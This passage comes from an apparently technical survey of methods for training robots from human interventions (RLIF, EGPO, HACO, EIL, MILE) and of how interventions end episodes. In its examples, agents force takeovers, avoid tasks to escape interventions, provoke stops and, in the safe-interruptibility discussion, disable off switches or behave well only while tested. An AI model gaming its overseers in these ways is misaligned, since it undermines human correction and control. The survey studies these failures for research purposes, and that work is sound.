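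The random interventions test whether the timing matters. They interrupt good and bad behaviour alike, so they carry no information about the robot's performance. On Walker2d, RLIF with random interventions scored roughly 107, 76 and 19, close to the skill of the three experts. RLIF seems to have become a form of imitation here. One possible explanation is that the random penalties fell on the robot's own steps, so the demonstrations, which carried no penalty, looked better. Luo and colleagues do not test this.

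Hopper fits the pattern less well. With random interventions, RLIF scored 104 on Hopper with a 40% expert and 75 with a 15% expert, although results varied a lot between runs. Because the interventions were random, the supervisor's judgement cannot explain those scores, but the 50 good demonstrations that training started with may account for part of them.

The comparison with HG-DAgger also changes both the learning method and the rule for intervening. For the DAgger-style methods, the program stepped in at random or when the robot's action differed from the expert's by more than a threshold. Only RLIF's supervisor used the reference value function, which on Walker2d was trained on data from a 110% expert. RLIF's score of 103 with the 20% expert therefore shows what is possible when a supervisor is excellent at judging the task but very poor at performing it. Real people who are poor at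 a task may well be worse at judging it too.

### A person and a real robot arm

Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm on two tasks, fitting a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm and hooking a folded cloth to pull it open. The policy used images from cameras mounted near the gripper to choose ten actions per second, and each attempt lasted at most five seconds.

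The operator held a 3D mouse. Touching it gave the operator control of the arm and gave the robot's previous action a reward of −1. Letting go returned control to the robot. Training began with five mediocre demonstrations. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm inserted the peg in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on the cloth task, it succeeded in 95% of trials.

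These are impressive results for so little training, particularly on the cloth, where it would be hard to write a program that scores the unfolding. But passing all 20 trials could be partly luck, since a policy that failed one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of doing so.

The operator's intervention rule also suited the method. They stepped in whenever the policy seemed to be performing poorly, rather than waiting for danger. They would presumably also have intervened if the arm had hovered above the hole without trying to insert the peg. The attempts were short and took place right in front of the operator, so mistakes had little chance of going unseen.

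### What the theorem guarantees

Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let $V^\pi$ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward, which the robot never sees. The best possible policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the one whose value function the supervisor uses as a judge, and $\tilde\pi$ is a policy that causes as few interventions as possible. Then

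$$V^{*}-V^{\tilde\pi}\;\le\;\min\bigl\{V^{*}-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^{*}-V^{\text{exp}}\bigr\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here δ is the supervisor's margin again. The learned policy disagrees with the expert at some rate and with the reference policy at some rate, and ε is the larger of the two. The corresponding bound for DAgger is the same except that the first term contains only the expert's shortfall:

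$$V^{*}-V^{\tilde\pi}\;\le\;V^{*}-V^{\text{exp}}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the best policy has a return of 100, the reference policy 95 and the expert 20. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 5. RLIF's policy would then be at most 10 points short of the best, while the bound for DAgger would allow a shortfall of 85. This seems to prove that good judgment about when to intervene can make up for poor control of the robot.

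The numbers in this example, however, violate the theorem's assumptions. Luo and colleagues assume that the reference policy and the expert would themselves go uninterrupted, or more exactly that no policy would cause fewer interventions than they do. In the proof, the supervisor objects to any action that is worth over δ less than the reference policy's action. An expert who never triggers such an objection loses at most δ per step compared with the reference policy. Over a whole run, this adds up to

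$$V^{\text{ref}}-V^{\text{exp}}\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}=\frac{0.5}{0.01}=50$$

The expert in the example is 75 points behind, so the supervisor would keep interrupting them. With a stricter supervisor (δ = 0.1), the expert could be at most 10 points behind. The theorem therefore allows the supervisor to be better than the expert, but only by an amount that shrinks as the supervisor becomes stricter.

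The supervisor in the experiments follows a different rule, comparing the robot's action with the expert's rather than the reference policy's. Under this rule, a robot that copied a terrible expert exactly would face no interruptions except false alarms, because its actions would never be worse than the expert's. Avoiding interventions would therefore not guarantee better performance than the expert's.

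RLIF did much better than that on Walker2d. The initial demonstrations can't be the whole reason, since training with random interventions started from the same demonstrations and reached only 19 with the weakest expert. The supervisor's timing clearly helped, but the evidence that RLIF can far surpass a weak expert comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

### When the judge is poor

All of this depends on interventions following bad actions more often than good ones. Luo and colleagues tested this dependence on Walker2d by replacing the reference value function with worse ones trained on data from weaker experts.

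| Expert who performs the corrections | Judge from 10% data | Judge from 60% data | Judge from 110% data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (110%) | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |
| Middle | 38.8 | 71.2 | 99.7 |
| Weak (20%) | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |

(The level of the middle expert is uncertain. It appears as 40% in this experiment and as 70% in the main results, with an identical score for the best judge.)

With the best judge, it hardly mattered who performed the corrections, since replacing the strong expert with the weak one lowered performance by only about six points. With the weak expert, replacing the best judge with the worst lowered performance by about 70 points. The result with the strong expert and the worst judge varied so much between runs that its average means little.

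The bottom-left score is also lower than the 44 that cloning achieved with the initial demonstrations, so with a poor judge and a poor operator, training on interventions was worse than leaving the cloned policy alone. A designer who chooses RLIF because the available supervisors are clumsy should first check whether they are good at spotting mistakes.

### When the intervention comes at the wrong moment

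A person can judge a robot well and still intervene at inconsistent times. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. Over half of the marks differed by more than a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

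On an arm that chooses ten actions per second, a timing difference of a third of a second moves RLIF's penalty by about three actions. A difference of 3.3 seconds moves it by 33, in attempts that last at most 50 actions. People may be more alert when supervising a live robot than when watching videos, and the operators knew that a video showed a failure only if they had been told or had seen it before. Still, the same person gave different labels to the same events.

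If the timing of interventions varies around the right moment, comparing many runs can average out some of the error. A consistent delay is harder to correct, because the penalty keeps falling on later actions, which may have been reasonable attempts to recover. Pronovost and colleagues simulated such delays with emergency stops and their own version of RLIF. The policy succeeded in 62% of attempts without a delay, 27% with a delay of 8 steps, and 1% with a delay of 32 steps. The decline was uneven, with a higher success rate at 12 steps than at 8, but the policy almost never succeeded at the longest delays.

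With GAINS, Zhang and colleagues try to make training less sensitive to inconsistent timing. An ordinary value function estimates only the average return of each action. If one action returns 10 half the time and −1 the other half, and another always returns 4.5, it gives both the same value. GAINS can distinguish them because it estimates the whole distribution of returns. When the robot gathers experience, it considers several actions from its policy and takes the one with the best average over the lower part of the distribution, which in this example is the second.

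In simulation, people decided when to intervene and programs performed the corrections. GAINS succeeded 94% of the time on a task that involved arranging boxes, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement over RLIF. RLIF did poorly on a real robot that had to insert a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operators intervened late or at the wrong moments because the task required precision and they could not see the plug properly.

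This contrasts with RLIF's perfect score at inserting a peg, but it is not a clean replication. Zhang and colleagues ran all methods in a common training system, and their set-up gave a reward of 10 for completing the task, a reward that the original RLIF does not have. They also did not vary the operators' timing separately on the real robot, so their explanation for the USB result remains a guess.

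The reward for success was important to GAINS. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the training loss so that this reward had less influence on each update. The robot broke fewer safety rules, but its success rate fell by 30.7% because it became too cautious to make progress.

RLIF has no such reward to offset the penalties, so it relies on a supervisor who objects to poor progress as well as to dangerous actions. The simulated supervisor did this, since it could intervene in any state where the robot's action was worse than the expert's. Many human supervisors will step in only when something is about to break. Pronovost and colleagues found that, with a supervisor of that kind, RLIF taught a simulated lunar lander to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground.

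## Combining corrections, costs and the supervisor's silence

RLIF learns mainly from when a supervisor steps in, while HG-DAgger copies what the supervisor does afterwards. Other methods use both, and a few also learn from periods when the supervisor does nothing. Much of this work comes from Bolei Zhou and his collaborators, who train simulated cars. Without a limit on interventions, their car learned to make the supervisor take over constantly, which is the opposite of the problem with the lander that stayed away from the ground.

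### EGPO: a limit on interventions

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used a program as the supervisor. It consists of an expert policy that already drives well and a switch that follows an explicit intervention rule. At each step, if the expert's probability of choosing the car's action is below a threshold, the switch replaces that action with the expert's.

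The car receives a task reward for progress along the road, plus 20 for reaching the destination. It keeps receiving this reward while the expert drives, so a car that does something alarming and then lets the expert drive can collect nearly the same return as the expert.

When Peng and colleagues trained a version without any limit on interventions, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, and the expert took over constantly. In tests without the expert, the car left the road every time and never reached its destination. The full method, EGPO (Expert Guided Policy Optimization), succeeded in 85% of tests.

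These forced takeovers are the opposite of task avoidance. The car causes many interventions because the supervisor then does the work for it. A designer who removes the intervention cost to prevent task avoidance may get forced takeovers instead.

EGPO handles this by limiting how much help the car may use:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le C$$

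Here $r_t$ is the task reward, and $c_t$ is 1 at every step where the expert is in control and 0 elsewhere. The experiments set *C* to 20, in episodes of up to 1,500 steps. To enforce the limit, Peng and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like a price on each step of help:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t-\lambda\left(\sum_t\gamma^t c_t-C\right)\right]$$

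EGPO raises the penalty for interventions while the car uses more help than the limit allows. Once the car uses less, the penalty can fall back to zero, leaving only the task reward. RLIF's penalty never falls, so it keeps favouring fewer interventions until there are none. In principle, EGPO therefore gives the car less reason than RLIF does to avoid a difficult junction just to eliminate the last few interventions.

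The usual way of updating the penalty weight λ keeps raising it while the car is over the limit, even if the car is already improving, so λ overshoots and then swings back. EGPO instead sets λ from the current excess, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. Without this change, training was unstable and the success rate fell to 67%.

A separate value function, the intervention critic $Q^C$, estimates how many steps of help will follow an action. The policy then favours actions with a high value of

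$$Q(s,a)-\lambda\,Q^C(s,a)$$

Suppose pulling out in front of traffic has a task value of 50 and leads to 8 steps of help, while waiting has a task value of 45 and leads to 2. With a penalty of 0.5 per step of help, pulling out scores 46 and waiting scores 44, so the policy pulls out. With a penalty of 1, they score 42 and 43, so the policy waits. Because task value and steps of help are estimated separately, changing the penalty doesn't require a new estimate of task value.

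EGPO also learns from the corrections. In states where the expert took over, training raises the estimated value of the expert's actions and lowers that of the actions the car's policy would choose.

On roads it had not seen during training, the EGPO policy succeeded almost as often as the expert (85% against 86%), while a DAgger policy reached 66% and a cloned policy 57%. The cloned policy had fewer collisions than EGPO, but it averaged about 15 km/h, compared with about 27 km/h for EGPO. Ranking the two by collisions alone would therefore have put the less successful one first.

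Peng and colleagues also set the task reward to zero and left everything else unchanged. The success rate fell only to 79%, which suggests that the interventions contained most of what the car needed to learn. In a small trial, a person replaced the program and supervised training on a single map. After 15,000 steps, the car succeeded in 90% of tests.

### HACO: a cost that depends on the correction

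Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, dropped the task reward altogether and used a human supervisor throughout. Their method, HACO, trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

The first term is a proxy value, which stands in for the missing reward. During a takeover, the system records both the person's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the policy proposed at the same moment. Training raises $Q(s,a_h)$ and lowers $Q(s,a_n)$, then spreads these values to earlier steps, as it would for an ordinary value function. The second term is a bonus for randomness, like the one in RLIF's learning algorithm. The last term estimates the future intervention cost.

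That cost depends on how far the policy's proposal points away from the correction:

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. Suppose the first number in an action is steering and the second is acceleration. The robot proposes (1, 0), a hard turn with no acceleration, and the person does (0.6, 0.8), a gentler turn while accelerating. Both actions have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the cost is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The cost would be 0 for identical actions and 2 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on the size of the actions, so if the robot proposes (0.1, 0) and the person does (1, 0), the cost is 0, although the robot's turn may be far too weak to avoid a crash.

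HACO assigns a cost only to the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the action proposed at that step is the one the person objected to. A long takeover therefore adds no more cost than a short one, whereas EGPO counts every step of the takeover.

They also tested what happens when parts of the design change:

| Version | Test success | Behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83% | Drives, but cautiously |
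| No intervention cost | 0% | Drives straight at the road's edge |
| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 0% | Stays at the starting point |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 40% | Not described |

Without the cost, the car again learned to force takeovers, although it had no task reward to collect while the person drove. Li and colleagues explain that the proxy value describes the car and the person driving together. Steering toward the edge makes the person take over, and the person's actions have high proxy values, so the combined driving is rated highly even though the car alone would crash.

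With a constant cost, the same method failed in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues attribute this to late takeovers, because a constant cost then penalises a car that has already begun to brake. The cosine version gives only a small penalty if the person also brakes. Each of these altered versions was trained only once, so the 40% is a rough figure, but noise is unlikely to explain a car that never moves or one that always leaves the road.

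HACO's cosine cost penalizes the robot for differing from the person's correction, so, unlike RLIF's penalty, it requires a person who drives well. With a clumsy operator, the robot would receive a large penalty for a good action that differed from the operator's.

Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person controlled the car for about 8,300 of them. The car violated safety about 30 times during training. A conventional reinforcement learning method with a hand-written reward reached about the same success rate, but needed a million steps and had nearly 2,800 violations.

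Li and colleagues acknowledge that HACO's cars drove cautiously. People usually slow a car down to rescue it, so the cars learned to drive slowly and to give way often at junctions. The share of steps under human control also fell during training, and some of that fall may be due to the cars' caution.

### PVP4Real: labelling values on real robots

HACO only requires the person's action to have a higher value than the robot's. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) assign specific values, high for the person's actions and low for the robot's actions that the person overrode. Training then spreads these values to unlabeled steps. Their tests of the method, PVP, used several control devices and included the driving game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

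Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, brought PVP to real robots under the name PVP4Real. At each step of a takeover, the value function incurs the loss

$$\bigl(Q(s,a_h)-B\bigr)^2+\bigl(Q(s,a_n)+B\bigr)^2$$

With *B* = 1, this pulls the value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. A further loss applies to every step, including those where the robot drove without interruption:

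$$\Bigl(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr)^2$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. There is no reward in this equation, so all the values come from the labels.

Suppose the robot heads towards a wall for two steps and the person then turns it away. The turn has a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, the equation gives the step before it a value of 0.9 and the step before that 0.81, because the turn was the best action available afterwards. RLIF would give the same two steps negative values. PVP4Real therefore penalises the action that the person overrode much more than the steps that led to it. This is useful when the person intervened late and the earlier steps were harmless, but it does less to train the robot to stay away from the wall.

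PVP4Real adds a cloning loss that makes the policy copy the corrections directly. It has no separate penalty for takeovers. HACO failed without one, so it is unclear why PVP4Real does not produce forced takeovers too. The fixed label of −1 may help, and so may the cloning loss, although PVP works without a cloning loss. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. In one task, the delivery robot drove along a corridor using colour and depth images, while people sometimes stepped into its path. In the other, each robot had to follow a walking person at a distance of about four metres. They trained each policy from scratch on 2,000 steps of experience, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes.

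| Corridor test (20 trials each) | Cloned policy | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Passing a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person, then resuming | 60% | 100% |

The tests counted a robot as failing if it got stuck where it should have kept moving, so it could not score well by standing still. The cloned policy sometimes got stuck, for example when facing a wall, where its demonstrations were little help.

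In the person-following task, the four-legged robot trained with PVP4Real succeeded in every trial, including when the person set off at a right angle to it. Training had included no demonstrations of that case, and the cloned policy never managed it. Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real only with cloning on the real robots. In simulated driving, PVP4Real completed more of the task than HACO with less human help, so its advantage probably isn't limited to weak baselines.

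### Predictive Preference Learning: extending a correction forwards

A person who sees a problem early may take over while the robot is still safe. The robot then has no example of what to do if it later gets closer to the danger. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) try to fill this gap by applying each correction to states that the robot would probably have reached without it.

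Before the robot acts, a predictor computes the path the robot would take if it repeated its proposed action for the next ten steps, or about one second. The person sees this path on the screen and takes over if it leads to a crash or some other unwanted result.

At each step of a takeover, the system takes the current state and the next *L* states on the path that the robot would have followed. It then assumes that in all of them the person would prefer their current action $a_h$ to the robot's action $a_n$. With *L* = 4, one step of steering away from a traffic cone gives five comparisons. For each of these states, here written $\tilde s$, the policy incurs the loss

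$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\Bigr)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy makes the person's action more likely relative to the robot's. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, the loss is about 0.77 if the person's action is a quarter as likely as the robot's and 0.63 if it is four times as likely. Versions of this loss are often used to train language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Cai and colleagues also use ordinary cloning of the corrections in the states where they actually happened.

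The comparisons become less reliable further along the path. A slight left turn may avoid the cone from ten metres away but not from two. If *L* is too small, the robot learns little about the dangerous states, and if it is too large, the robot learns to apply corrections in states where they would not work. Cai and colleagues derive a bound on the policy's shortfall that includes both errors. In the driving simulator, *L* = 4 worked best.

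Five students supervised training there. After 10,000 steps, the new method succeeded in 76% of tests, compared with 46% for PVP and 11% for HACO. Li and colleagues reported 83% for HACO, but after 30,000 steps, so the low figure mostly shows that HACO learns more slowly. People also controlled the car less often with the new method, for 29% of the steps compared with 49% for PVP.

Further experiments, with a program as the supervisor, show that both losses matter. The full method succeeded in 81% of tests, the cloning loss alone in 42% and the preference loss alone in 4%. When random actions replaced the robot's rejected ones, the full method succeeded in only 38%, so the robot's own mistakes were valuable data.

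All these experiments took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the person's corrections are good. It also changes when people intervene, since they react to a predicted path as well as to what the robot has done. If the predictor shows a crash that the robot would have avoided at the next step, the person may take over from a competent policy, and training will apply that unnecessary correction to several states.

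### Expert Intervention Learning: silence as approval

Neither loss in Predictive Preference Learning uses the steps where the person left the robot alone. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), treats those steps as evidence that the robot was doing well enough.

EIL divides a recording into three parts. It labels the robot's uninterrupted steps as good enough, except for a short stretch before each takeover, which it labels as bad. The start of the takeover is bad too, because the car is still in trouble when the expert takes the wheel, but the expert's actions show the best way out.

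In EIL, *Q* is a cost, so lower values are better, and the robot chooses the action with the lowest value. The labels become constraints on *Q*, with a threshold *B* between acceptable and unacceptable:

| Part of the recording | Constraint | Loss when *Q* violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | $Q(s,a)\le B$ | $\max(0,\;Q(s,a)-B)$ |
| Bad | $Q(s,a)>B$ | $\max(0,\;B-Q(s,a))$ |
| Correction | $Q(s,a_h)<Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'}\max(0,\;Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a'))$ |

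Suppose the threshold *B* is 1. If *Q* gives uninterrupted driving down the middle of the track a cost of 1.4, the loss is 0.4. If *Q* gives the start of a skid a cost of 0.7, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero once *Q* is on the correct side of the threshold. EIL therefore does not train the car to copy its uninterrupted driving exactly, and another action can still be better.

In the experiments, EIL learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute of driving. According to the published reviews of Spencer and colleagues' paper, EIL consistently beat HG-DAgger in simulation but needed somewhat more expert data on a real car. One reviewer objected that HG-DAgger had received less training data than EIL, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

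The reviewers were more worried about the labels. The designer has to choose how many steps before a takeover count as bad, and the right number may differ from person to person. If the window covers five steps but the expert takes over eight steps after the mistake, EIL labels the mistake as good enough and the last five steps before the takeover as bad, even if the car was already recovering.

EIL also has trouble when corrections pass an obstacle on different sides. Another reviewer pointed out that the correction loss then requires left to be better than right and right to be better than left, which no value function can satisfy.

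An expert's standard for "good enough" can also change. They may tolerate wobbly driving from a beginner but interrupt the same driving a week later. If the old recordings stay in the dataset, the wobbling is still labeled as acceptable.

These problems may help explain why EIL did poorly in later comparisons. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with five students, it succeeded in only 1% of driving tests after 10,000 steps. It was much more competitive at wiping a table in simulation, where it reached 53%, against 58% for PVP and 51% for intervention-weighted regression. Peng and colleagues suspect that learning step by step from unreliable robot actions lets errors build up, and they note that EIL's window needs careful tuning.

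### MILE: predicting when a person would step in

EIL gives every uninterrupted step outside the window the same label. But silence is much stronger evidence that an action was acceptable when the robot is driving beside a cliff than when it is waiting in an empty car park, because the supervisor would almost certainly have intervened if the robot had acted badly near the cliff. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, can make this distinction because it models when the supervisor would intervene.

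The model assumes that a person intervenes when their own action seems sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do. Their expectation may be wrong, since they can't see inside the policy. In a simplified form, the probability of an intervention is

$$p(s)=\Phi\Bigl(\log\pi(a_h\mid s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]-c\Bigr)$$

Here π is the policy being trained, which should come to reflect what the person wants, and $\hat\pi$ is what the person expects the robot to do. The number *c* is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability.

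Suppose π gives the person's preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the action they expect from the robot a probability of 0.1, and *c* is 1. The difference between the logarithms is about 1.8, and the predicted probability of an intervention is about 79%. If the expected action had a probability of 0.5 instead, the predicted probability of an intervention would be about 21%.

Training compares these predictions with what happened. A simple loss for a step without an intervention is

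$$-\log\bigl(1-p(s)\bigr)$$

and for a step with one it is

$$-\log p(s)-\log\pi(a_h\mid s)$$

The last term is ordinary cloning of the correction. If the model predicted a 79% chance of intervention and the person does nothing, the loss is about 1.5, and training shifts the policy towards what the person expected the robot to do. If the model predicted a 21% chance, the loss is about 0.2, and training on the person's silence changes the policy little.

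Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE in several simulated environments, on a real manipulation task and in a study with human participants. Its main advantage over EIL is that the designer does not have to decide which steps before a takeover were bad, but the designer does have to trust the model of the person. If someone intervenes because they enjoy driving or need to clear the room, a model based on the quality of actions will wrongly treat the intervention as evidence that the robot was acting badly.

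### What silence is worth

Both EIL and MILE need a supervisor who is watching. Suppose a person interrupts 90% of bad actions and 5% of good ones. Silence then follows 10% of bad actions and 95% of good ones, so it is 9.5 times as likely after a good action. If the same person watches only half the time, at random, silence follows 55% of bad actions and 97.5% of good ones, so it is only 1.8 times as likely after a good action. A method that still treats silence as strong approval will learn to repeat mistakes, particularly if the mistakes tend to happen where the person is not looking.

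A designer could model inattention by lowering the predicted probability of an intervention, but would need to know how often and where the person looks away. Gaze tracking or occasional test errors could help estimate this. One of Spencer and colleagues' reviewers doubted that people can stay alert enough when one or two seconds matter, as in supervising a self-driving car.

HACO does not label silence as approval, but its safety guarantee depends on attention too. Li and colleagues bound the expected number of failures during training, with later ones discounted, by

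$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right]$$

where ε limits how often the person's own actions are unsafe, κ limits how often they let an unsafe action pass, and *K'* measures how wide a range of actions they tolerate. With γ = 0.99, raising κ by only 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound. The guarantee covers driving with the person present, and it says nothing about how safely the car drives alone.

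The main methods so far use the parts of a recording as follows:

| Method | The correction | The robot's actions at or before a takeover | Steps without an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies it | Discards them | Discards them |
| Intervention-weighted regression | Copies it with extra weight | Copies the steps before it | Copies them |
| RLIF | Stores it as experience with no penalty | Penalises the last action before it | Gives them a reward of 0 |
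| EGPO | Raises its value | Lowers the value of the policy's actions and limits the steps of help | Uses them with the task reward |
| HACO | Raises its value | Lowers the value of overridden actions and charges for the first one | Uses them as experience with no cost |
| PVP4Real | Copies it and labels it +1 | Labels overridden actions −1 | Gives them values that spread from the labels |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Copies it and prefers it in predicted states | Makes overridden actions less likely there | Does not use them |
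| EIL | Ranks it above all other actions | Labels a short stretch as bad | Labels them as good enough |
| MILE | Copies it | Learns from when the person stepped in | Learns from when the person did not |

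## Deciding how an intervention ends the episode

A robot can learn to avoid interventions even if nobody has set a penalty for them. For Kendall and colleagues' lane-following car, ending the episode early was enough to make takeovers worth avoiding. How much an early end matters depends on what future reward the training code counts after it, and in many systems one true-or-false label on the last recorded step determines this.

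### Termination and truncation

Suppose the supervisor presses the emergency stop just after the robot takes an action. The value function needs a target for that action. Let *r* be the reward for the step, *s'* the state in which the stop catches the robot, and *V*(*s'*) the estimated return from there if the robot had carried on. The designer can choose between two targets:

$$\text{termination: } r \qquad\qquad \text{truncation: } r+\gamma V(s')$$

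If an intervention is recorded as a termination, the learning target includes no reward after the stop. If it is recorded as a truncation, the recording still ends there, but the target includes an estimate of the reward that would have followed. The two targets differ by this estimate after discounting, γ*V*(*s'*), which can be far larger than any penalty the designer would choose deliberately.

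If a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, its future value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 when it can continue indefinitely. Treating an intervention as truncation gives the last action a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as if nobody had stopped the robot. Treating it as termination reduces the target by 99, to 1, whereas an explicit intervention penalty of 1 would reduce it by only 1.

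The effect reverses when the rewards are negative. Designers often give a robot −1 per step so that it finishes quickly, and a robot far from finishing may then have a future value close to −100.

| Reward per step | Future value | Target with truncation | Target with termination | Effect of terminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | Loses 99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| −1 | −100 | −100 | −1 | Gains 99 |

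In the last row, a stop gives the robot a higher return than any other outcome, so training will favour actions that provoke the supervisor into stopping it.

RLIF's rewards are always 0 or −1, so terminating at an intervention could have this effect there too. Suppose a clumsy policy can expect further penalties with a value of −3 after the current one. Truncation gives the action a target of −1 + 0.99 × (−3) = −3.97, while termination gives it −1, so the policy would escape the later penalties by being stopped once. After a takeover, the run can continue through the correction, but after an emergency stop the designer has to choose between truncation and termination.

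### A penalty nobody set

Pronovost and colleagues tested the effect of termination alone on a simulated lunar lander. Their method starts from a prior policy, the one the robot has before training on interventions begins. It normally gives a reward of −1 for each emergency stop and discourages large departures from the prior policy. For this test, they set the intervention reward to zero, which should have left the lander flying as the prior policy did. But they marked each stop as a termination, and the lander learned to avoid stops. Its intervention rate fell while its success rate collapsed, so tracking only interventions would have shown an improvement.

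Their explanation is that a policy can't collect any more reward once the episode ends, and that this loss outweighs everything else in the objective, including the penalty for departing from the prior policy. Their written objective does not quite predict this. Without an intervention cost, it contains only that penalty, so a policy that copied the prior exactly would score zero however early its runs ended. Something in the implementation probably gave continued flight a positive value, possibly the bonus for randomness, whose weight the software adjusted automatically. The size of the effect, and perhaps even its direction, could therefore differ in another system.

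Their remedy is truncation. If *e* is 1 when the supervisor stops the lander and 0 otherwise, the target at a stop changes from −*e* to

$$-e+\gamma V(s')$$

Truncation also has a theoretical justification. The proofs behind the method assume that the environment's rules stay fixed. Termination appears to change those rules, because in the training data some actions lead to a state from which nothing follows, although the lander would really have kept flying. With truncation, the designer sets the penalty for a stop.

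Truncation depends on a good estimate of *V*(*s'*), but stopping the robot keeps evidence needed for that estimate out of the data. If the supervisor halts the lander before every crash, no recording contains a crash, and nothing lowers the estimated value of falling fast near the ground. If the designer truncates and sets no cost, the robot may therefore learn nothing from the stops. It needs the cost, the person's corrections or other information about what was wrong.

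### Stops that really end the task

Termination is the better choice when no more reward could have followed. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider a person who interrupts a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) summarises their model. After the interruption, the car is in a state that it cannot leave and where every reward is 0. The probability of an interruption at step *h* depends on the total discomfort so far:

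$$P(\text{stop at step } h)=z\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h-1}c_t(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here $c_t$ is the discomfort that one action adds, and *z* turns the total into a probability. A passenger may put up with several sharp turns and then end the ride at the next mild one. The last action before the stop may therefore not be the main cause, but RLIF would penalize only that action.

Tennenholtz and colleagues estimate the costs from data and adjust the discount factor to include the probability of a stop. In the simplest version, a 5% chance of a stop at each step would turn a discount factor of 0.99 into 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. The value of a reward of 1 per step would fall from 100 to about 17. Training therefore steers the car away from situations in which passengers give up. The designer wants this, because an abandoned ride is a real failure. But when an engineer halts a robot during training to protect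 its gearbox, the stop is part of the training set-up, and the finished robot should not plan around it.

### Overrides that do not end the run

Marking the end correctly is not always enough, because a robot can also learn to avoid interventions that leave the episode running. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. If we ignore the time spent going out, the average reward for working outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. It learns this task avoidance even though the person intervenes only to keep it dry and the designer set no penalty for interventions.

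Whether a robot learns this depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse the problem with a modified-action Markov decision process. This is the usual model of states, actions and rewards with one addition:

$$P_A(a\mid \pi,s)$$

This is the probability that the robot actually executes action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. If nobody interferes, it equals π(*a*|*s*). If a supervisor always brakes when the robot is near a wall, the probability of braking there is 1, whatever the policy proposes. The probability may depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the robot in simulation before letting it act.

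A robot can reduce these overrides in two ways. It can move to states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by staying out of sight or disabling an off switch. It can also change what its policy does so that the supervisor has no reason to interfere. The second way includes both real improvement and behaving well only when the supervisor is testing it.

### Which learners respond

A small example shows how the algorithms differ. A robot can do a job for a reward of 5 or head for a doorway, which gives no immediate reward. At the doorway, going through gives a reward of 10 and waiting gives 2, and the run ends after either. The supervisor makes the robot wait 80% of the time. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

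Q-learning bases its target on the best action available in the next state:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

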